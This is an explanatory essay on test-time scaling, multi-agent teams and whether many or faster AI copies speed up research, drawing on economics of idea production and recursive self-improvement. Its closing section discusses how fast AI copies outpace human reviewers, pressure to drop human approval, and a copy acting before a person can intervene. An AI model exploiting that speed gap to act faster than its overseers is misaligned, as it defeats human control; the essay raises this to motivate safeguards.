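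An unreliable checker can be nearly useless for hard questions. If one attempt in 1,000 is correct, and the checker accepts every correct attempt and 1% of wrong ones, 100,000 attempts yield 100 correct and 999 wrong accepted answers. Only about 9% of the accepted answers are right, and more attempts don't improve that share. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) accordingly describes voting as more robust than choosing by score, but with a more fixed ceiling.

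Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, estimated that when answers are easy to check, developers could usefully apply up to a million times as much computation to answering and cut training computation by a factor of about 1,000. When answers are hard to check, they could usefully apply only about 28 times as much to answering and cut training computation by a factor of 10. The researchers had seen the larger trade-off only in programming problems and formal mathematics.

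*BatchParScale* (2026) describes two related findings from 2024. Snell and colleagues found that extra computation while answering can sometimes improve results more efficiently than a larger model. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown and colleagues took far more samples per question and found that coverage can keep rising, especially where software can check answers reliably.

Independent attempts are a poor way to get through a long chain of steps, even if a perfect checker can identify a successful attempt. If a copy gets each step right 90% of the time and can't notice its errors, it completes 20 steps correctly in 12% of attempts, so it needs about eight attempts on average. For 100 steps, it needs about 38,000. A copy that could check each step and repeat the failures would need only about 111 steps, but it would have to take them in order. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time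 Scaling* (2026) describes a similar pattern across questions, where each further question often takes exponentially more computation once the easy ones are solved.

### Longer reasoning against more attempts

Several experiments have compared one long chain of reasoning with several separate attempts that use the same total number of tokens. The long chain is usually more accurate when voting chooses among the separate attempts. *L1* (2025), which trains models to reason at a chosen length, found majority voting almost always worse than a longer chain with the same number of tokens on mathematical problems, although voting still added more than 10% in some cases. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested whether models could carry out many steps in a row without error. Majority voting among answers written without reasoning improved the 12-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma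 3 only slightly, while written reasoning with as many tokens improved it far more.

*s1* (2025) has evidence for both longer reasoning and parallel search. Forcing a model to continue reasoning raised its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, from 50% to 57%, or two more correct answers out of 30. But a search with 16 parallel lines of reasoning, in which a scoring model helps decide which lines to continue, improved more with added computation than majority voting or longer reasoning did. Parallel search also avoids the limit on how much text a model can process at once.

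Results conflict more when the serial method is revising a finished answer. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) asked two reasoning models, QwQ and R1-Distill-32B, either to revise their answers up to 40 times or to write 10 independent solutions. For the same number of tokens, independent solutions raised coverage much more. This agrees with a 2023 study described in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), which concluded that language models could not correct their own solutions.

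Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, found nearly the opposite. They tested five open models on three reasoning benchmarks, and chains that built on earlier attempts beat independent chains with voting in 95.6% of configurations, by up to 46.7% in accuracy. Part of the disagreement may come from what each team measured. Varied attempts help coverage because one correct attempt is enough, even if the model later abandons it, while accuracy depends on the final answer.

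Longer chains are not always better, either. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared several answers to the same question. On mathematics benchmarks, the answer with the shortest reasoning was right more often than a random one, by 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points on average, and used 25 to 50% fewer tokens. The answer with the longest reasoning was right less often than a random one, by 5.4 to 18.8 points. This is probably because a model writes more after it makes a mistake, so these results don't show that cutting a chain short would improve it.

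*Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a method that uses more copies to save time. It starts k attempts together, stops them all when the first m have finished, and takes a vote among those m. With m = 3, the method beat ordinary majority voting at every budget tested.

Combining the two approaches works well for programming. *S* (2025) describes a system that writes several programs in parallel, improves them over several rounds and chooses among them. With R1-Distill-32B, it beat majority voting among 16 programs by 9.9% and two rounds of debugging a single program by 15.6%. Part of the gain may come from using more computation, since the three methods did not necessarily use the same amount.

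Methods that use the same number of tokens can also take very different amounts of time. At 50 tokens a second, one chain of 16,000 tokens takes 5 minutes and 20 seconds, while 16 parallel chains of 1,000 tokens take 20 seconds. A user with a deadline may therefore prefer parallel attempts even where they are less accurate per token. But if a problem needs a chain of 16,000 tokens, none of the short attempts will finish it.

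Developers now train models to decide when to branch. *SPIRAL* (2026) trains a model to reason at length, make independent attempts and combine them into a final answer. *Parason* (2026) distinguishes branches that handle different parts of a problem from branches that try the same part in different ways. It measures delay by the longest branch, so if a model writes 1,000 tokens and then splits into branches of 500, 800 and 2,000, the delay is 3,000 tokens out of a total of 4,300.

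### Teams of agents

Agents working on a larger task can also talk to each other and divide the work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. Agents in an independent team work separately, and software joins their results. A centralised team has a lead agent that assigns and checks work. Members of a decentralised team debate. A hybrid team has a lead agent and some direct contact between members. The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest from 2025, in 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark.

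The table shows average success rates. Some figures for independent teams are calculated from the percentage changes that Kim and colleagues report.

| Task | Single agent | Independent team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | 55% | 63.1% |
| Finding information on websites (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | 21% | 34.7% |
| Office work with 16 tools (WorkBench) | 62.9% | 56% | 66.4% |
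| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | 44.4% | 51.1% |
| Making objects in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | 17.0% | 34.6% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One agent can read news about regulation while a second studies company filings and a third looks at operations, and a lead agent combines their findings. Centralised teams did best on this task, with a relative gain of 80.8% over single agents.

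In PlanCraft, each action changes what the agent can do next. To make a stone wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three agents, though only the crafting needed to be a separate job. Every kind of team did 39 to 70% worse than a single agent.

Splitting a task among agents also splits the information about it. A single agent has everything it has done in one text, while team members must summarise their work in messages and may leave out something that matters later. A lead agent can catch some mistakes, which helps explain why independent teams usually did worst. These teams had no vote or checker, so their results are a weak test of what independent attempts can achieve.

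Kim and colleagues also found that teams tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This was their most robust statistical result, but it isn't a strict rule, since decentralised teams gained 3.5 percentage points on WorkBench, where a single agent scored 62.9%. The software results are less certain because each combination was tested on only 20 tasks, so each score has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

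It is also unclear whether teams and single agents had equal budgets. Kim and colleagues say they gave both the same total number of reasoning tokens. But teams took 58 to 515% more turns, which the paper elsewhere equates with 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens. If the budgets were equal, each team member had fewer tokens to reason with, which would have hurt most on sequential tasks. If teams used more tokens, part of their gain in financial analysis may come from extra computation. Neither explanation easily accounts for a contrast as large as the one between financial analysis and PlanCraft.

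Coordination eventually limits how large a team can usefully be. In tests with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while decentralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. Kim and colleagues note that delay also grew with the number of agents, often without a matching gain in success, so a team doesn't necessarily finish sooner. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a similar turning point for teams that build web applications. Token use per agent fell until teams reached about eight agents, then rose as coordination took up more of the work.

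## Whether many copies advance research as much as faster ones

A thousand copies of a model can try a thousand research ideas at once, but the best idea to try next often depends on how the last one turned out. Research therefore includes some work that can be divided among copies and some that must be done in order. How well many copies can replace a faster one depends on the balance between these two kinds of work, and on how long the work has to wait for experiments.

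### The parallelisation penalty

Economists use an exponent, λ (lambda), to describe how adding researchers affects the speed of progress. N times as many researchers make progress N^λ times as fast. A hundredfold increase in researchers therefore makes progress a hundred times as fast if λ is 1, but only ten times as fast if λ is 0.5. The usual explanation for a λ below 1 is that researchers "step on each other's toes" when separate teams solve the same problem or race for the same patent.

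Extra speed avoids this penalty. If the same researchers think, write and reply 100 times as fast, and their experiments also run 100 times as fast, they do a century of research in a year, and each step can still build on the one before. A hundredfold speedup in research is the upper limit, because experiments usually don't speed up along with the researchers.

If we ignore experiments for now, N times as many copies, each s times as fast, make progress s × N^λ times as fast. Under the k² rule from "Many copies or fast copies from a fixed pool of chips", a company trades k³ copies for each copy that is k² times as fast, so the pace of research changes by a factor of k^(2 − 3λ). Faster copies are therefore better if λ is below 2/3.

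Delays between chips increase the number of chips needed to make a copy faster. The table applies the formula to the earlier example of 26,000 H100s running a 70-billion-weight model, with the pace for groups of four chips set to 1.

| Chips per group | Copies | Tokens per second, each copy | Pace, λ = 0.3 | Pace, λ = 0.5 | Pace, λ = 0.7 | Pace, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.9 million | 90 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
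| 8 | 960,000 | 156 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 16 | 480,000 | 221 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 26 | 295,000 | 236 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

A moderate increase in speed is worth the lost copies whenever λ is below about 0.8. Gaining the last few tokens per second isn't worth it at any of these values of λ. The differences are fairly small because GPUs can't make a copy of this size much faster.

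### Where the exponent comes from

The exponent goes back to Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Earlier models implied that an economy with more researchers should grow faster, and Jones argued that the records of industrialised countries contradicted this. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write his law as

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ,

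where A is the level of technology, I is research input, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant. The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances.

Economists can estimate the ratio λ/β from long-run trends, but not λ itself. If technology grows at a steady rate, the increase in I^λ must offset the decrease in A^(−β), so λ times the growth rate of research input equals β times the growth rate of technology. If technology improves by 2% a year while research input grows by 4%, λ/β is 0.5, but λ could be 1 with β at 2, or 0.5 with β at 1. To separate them, economists need data in which research input rises and falls independently of the trend, and such data are rare.

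Measuring research input is also hard. Erdil and colleagues note that for progress in the chess program Stockfish, one could count either the people working on leading chess programs or everyone in the world working on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrower count can grow far faster than the broader one. They report that often no measure of input fits the data significantly better than assuming λ = 0, meaning that research effort has no effect. That is implausible, so the result mainly shows how weak the data are.

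Published estimates vary accordingly, and a table in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists exponents from 0.10 to 0.85. With these exponents, a hundred times as many researchers would make progress between 1.6 and 50 times as fast. Several of the low estimates come from patent counts, which can be misleading because they reflect changes in patent law as well as research. Sequeira and Neves pooled many earlier estimates in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (2020), and Erdil and colleagues interpret the results as evidence of fairly strong diminishing returns.

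Exponents estimated from people may not apply to copies of a model. A field's new hires may be less productive than the people already there, which lowers the measured exponent, whereas a new copy is as able as the first. But copies may be so similar that they keep producing the same ideas. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that the more agents and computing power a company puts into a problem, the more loss and repetition it gets.

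The historical data also contain no test of speed, because people all think at roughly similar rates. Nobody has been able to compare a laboratory whose staff think ten times as fast with one that has ten times the staff, so the claim that speed avoids the penalty rests on reasoning about serial work, not on measurement.

### The case for speed

The best-developed argument for large gains is a thought experiment by Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. They imagine three AI companies that differ in staff and working time but have the same total computing power, 10 million H100s running for a year.

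| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Ability | nobody above today's median | ordinary mix | all world-class |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers, each 50 times as fast as a person. Working day and night accounts for about a factor of three of that speed, and better coordination accounts for some of the rest. That leaves a factor of at most about 17, or 140 tokens a second at the human rate of 8.4 used earlier. The fastest services on Nvidia chips already reached that rate with a 70-billion-weight model in 2024. The speed is therefore less extreme than it sounds, though the scenario assumes that a copy this fast matches the best human researchers.

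Most people would expect SlowCorp to get very little done. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its time to match SlowCorp's whole output. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is about as large as the one from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so it should also bring at least a tenfold gain, and his best guess is twentyfold. Anyone who expects a much smaller gain has to explain why today's companies happen to be at the point where extra speed stops helping.

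The post includes a parallelisation penalty that grows with the size of the workforce. Its staff figures are equivalent to an exponent of 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 employees and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000, so the fiftyfold increase in staff speeds up research only about as much as the fivefold one, by a factor of roughly three. Multiplying this by 50 for speed would make research about 160 times as fast, even without the gain in ability. The guess of 20 is an eighth of that, so it already assumes that something other than labour limits research.

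One objection is that companies hire staff and buy chips in proportions that suit each other. A farmer with a hundredth of the usual water harvests far less wheat, but a hundred times the usual water hardly improves the harvest. SlowCorp's 800 people would have to keep about 520 million chips busy for a week. Much of the company's failure would come from that mismatch, and AutomatedCorp wouldn't gain from the opposite one.

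Greenblatt and Lifland reply that AI researchers now use more than 10 million times as much computing power as in 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet appeared, and that neither labour nor computing power stopped being useful during that growth. This answers the objection only if progress depends on total computing power. The largest models grew too, so the number of full-size experiments a company could run grew much less. If progress depends on those experiments, the period since 2012 doesn't show what happens when labour grows faster than their number.

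The post acknowledges that the analogy is also misleading about training time. A company with 50 years could train a model for five years on 50,000 H100s. A real automated company would have to fit that run into a tenth of a year on 2.5 million H100s, which works only if the training can be split efficiently across that many chips (see "How many replicas can usefully train one model").

### When experiments set the pace

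By Amdahl's law, if experiments take half of a project's time, even infinitely fast thinking can only double the project's pace. Thinking 30 times as fast makes the project 1.94 times as fast, so thinking even faster adds almost nothing.

An experiment can delay research because it takes a long time to run or because it has to wait for chips that other experiments are using. If the run takes a week, a fast copy of the model waits the same week as a slow one. Adding chips shortens the queue but usually does less to shorten the run itself. Copies that think about research also need chips, so running more of them can lengthen the queue. Without extra chips, extra copies help mainly by choosing and preparing experiments better.

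The interviews in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) give some idea of how much time experiments take. In March 2024 the interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast, which would multiply the labour by 900. In this scenario, the computing power for experiments would keep growing at its recent rate, and the copies would have their own additional chips.

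The last column of the table gives the share of today's research time that faster thinking could not shorten. It is calculated with Amdahl's law, assuming that each researcher's near-term estimate is right and that thinking becomes 30 times as fast.

| Researcher | Near-term estimate | Pace | Pace over longer periods | Implied share that can't speed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years of progress in 2 | 1.5× | 2–3× | 66% |
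| 2 | 5 years in 1.5 | 3.3× | – | 28% |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20× | – | 2% |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3 | 10× | 2.5–3.3× | 7% |
| 5 | 3 years in 1 | 3× | 5–10× | 31% |

Forethought summarises the range as 2 to 20 times, though the lowest single estimate is 1.5. Every estimate is below 30, even though each copy is 30 times as fast and there are also 30 times as many. Most of the researchers said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said there was already a backlog of experiments.

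Amdahl's law assumes that the slow part stays the same, but copies with plenty of time to think could redesign it. They could catch mistakes before an experiment starts, stop hopeless runs early, and test ideas on smaller models. The researchers' estimates of the speedup to experimental work ranged from 5% to fivefold for removing all bugs, and from 5% to tenfold for moving experiments to smaller scales.

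Small experiments can't replace all large ones, because some methods only work at scale. One researcher gave the example of training on human feedback, which improved GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. Researchers who had tested it only on small models could have abandoned it.

The interviewers spoke to only five people, whom they found through their own professional networks and consider most representative of researchers who expect fairly fast progress. The interviews are better evidence that experiments matter than they are for any particular number.

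Outside AI research, the delays may be harder to avoid. One interviewee pointed out that robotics, protein folding and fusion reactor control all need data from the physical world, and suggested using abundant AI labour to get this feedback faster. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* also says that much research may need technical equipment and laboratories as well as researchers.

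### The case for numbers

Epoch AI has a model in which numbers carry no penalty at all. Output doubles whenever the number of copies doubles. The model also includes the trade-off between training and running computation from "Many copies or fast copies from a fixed pool of chips". If ten times as much training makes each copy 10^c times as productive per chip, the two assumptions together give

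output = constant × running computation × (training computation)^c.

The rough estimate given there corresponds to a c of about 1. Suppose a company uses 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model and the same amount to run it, then doubles both. It has twice as many copies, each worth two of the old ones, so it gets four times the output from twice the computation. Doubling a human workforce doesn't have this effect, because adding people doesn't make each person better educated.

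The model describes separate tasks well, such as translating documents for different customers. Epoch says the model's output could also be research, but lists proportional scaling with the number of AI workers among its unrealistic assumptions. If a parallelisation penalty makes research progress grow only as output to the power λ, doubling all the computation multiplies progress by 2^(λ(1 + c)). With c at 1 and λ at 0.5, progress exactly doubles, and the extra gain from training once and deploying many copies disappears. With a smaller λ, progress less than doubles.

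### How far labour can replace computing power

Economists have also tried to measure whether labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how much companies shift between inputs when relative prices change. If σ is above 1, a company with enough labour can manage with little computing power. If it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output, however much there is of the other.

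The table shows what 900 times the labour would achieve with no extra computing power, as calculated with Whitfill and Wu's formula, giving both inputs equal weight. The last column adds a parallelisation penalty.

| σ | Effective research effort | Pace of progress, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | about 300× | 17× |
| 1 | 30× | 5.5× |
| 0.5 | 2× | 1.4× |
| close to 0 | 1× | 1× |

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used much more of it per employee. Using total computing power, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which makes labour a good substitute for computing power. But larger models made each full-size experiment more expensive. When they counted full-size experiments instead, σ was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their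 model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

Neither estimate is conclusive. Both rest on 27 observations, some with guessed wages and chip types. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing. Because the second model already accounts for training computing, headcount is the only quantity left from which to estimate σ. They acknowledge that the second estimate especially could be badly wrong if the ratio of research to training computing changed over time.

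In Whitfill and Wu's model, if labour substitutes well for computing power, the effect of replacing all human researchers with AI systems depends on λ. Progress in algorithms then keeps accelerating if λ is larger than β, which means that extra researchers add more than the growing difficulty of finding ideas takes away. If labour substitutes poorly, progress can accelerate without limit only if ideas become easier to find as technology improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

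A shortage of human skills can limit progress in the same way. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as a set of tasks that complement one another, some of which only people can do. More efficient models provide more AI research labour per chip, while more capable ones also take over some of the human tasks. Extra copies of the same model add labour only on tasks it can already do.

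### A test of the feedback loop

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that for progress to keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power, each additional point AI gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index must raise research effort by about 15%. The index combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

The figure comes from following the loop once. The efficiency of training algorithms and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year, so 15% more research effort should eventually make algorithms about 15% more efficient. For small gains, each 1% increase in efficiency raises the index by about 0.065 points, so a 15% increase adds about one point and the loop begins again. If the effect is weaker, each round adds less than the one before.

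Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, studies had found no clear gain in engineers' productivity from AI. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, and the survey was about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. However, an average over the whole period can hide a recent rise, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect is getting stronger.

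The model accounts for the number of copies but not their speed. It counts AI researchers by the computation spent on running them, adjusted for ability. With this adjustment, one more point on the index is worth about 16 to 35% more copies. If a company used the same chips to run fewer, faster copies, the model would count the same number of "researchers", even if chains of dependent work finished sooner.

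OpenAI's use of its chips is some evidence that extra copies help. Cunningham and colleagues cite the company's July 2026 report that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The starting share may have been tiny, but OpenAI evidently preferred this use of the chips to running more experiments.

The paper also discusses what might stop acceleration, including shortages of data, experiments and chips. In a note on the paper, METR (2026), which measures AI capabilities, calls the effect of better models on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link. The note's two authors, who also worked on the paper, don't find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

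### What speed and numbers mean for human reviewers

A person who reads 300 words a minute for eight hours a day gets through about 190,000 tokens. One copy that writes 50 tokens a second around the clock produces 4.3 million tokens a day, so reading everything it writes would take about 22 people. Reading the output of a thousand copies would take about 22,000.

This burden grows with total output, but research progress may grow more slowly. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many copies give reviewers a hundred times as much to read for ten times the progress. One of Forethought's interviewees feared that the copies might also "create more work for each other" by having to review each other's code, until adding more of them slowed the project down. Another expected abundant AI labour to produce well-tested and well-documented code, with a log of why each experiment was run and what it showed.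 That would make human review easier, provided that reviewers can trust the log.

Companies can divide a large volume of reading among more reviewers, or check only a sample. Extra reviewers help much less when the work is fast. Suppose a copy works for ten hours and then waits one hour for a person's approval. If the copy becomes 15 times as fast, its work takes 40 minutes, and the approval takes 60% of the total time. Dropping the review would then make the whole process 2.5 times as fast, whereas with the slower copy it would have made the process only 10% faster. Faster copies therefore increase the pressure to drop human approval.

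Speed can also be an advantage in a direct contest. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* describes a robot hand that wins every round of rock-paper-scissors. It uses a high-speed camera to see which shape the person is forming and responds in time, which takes no great intelligence. The essay doesn't discuss people who supervise AI, but its argument applies to anyone trying to stop a harmful action after noticing it. If a person takes ten seconds to react, a copy can write 500 tokens in that time at 50 tokens a second, and 7,500 at 750. Safeguards against very fast copies would have to work automatically or block certain actions in advance.

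Cunningham and colleagues are concerned about the overall pace of AI progress. They warn that sudden increases in ability would leave less time to put technical and social safeguards in place, and that regulators, courts and democratic procedures might fall behind.
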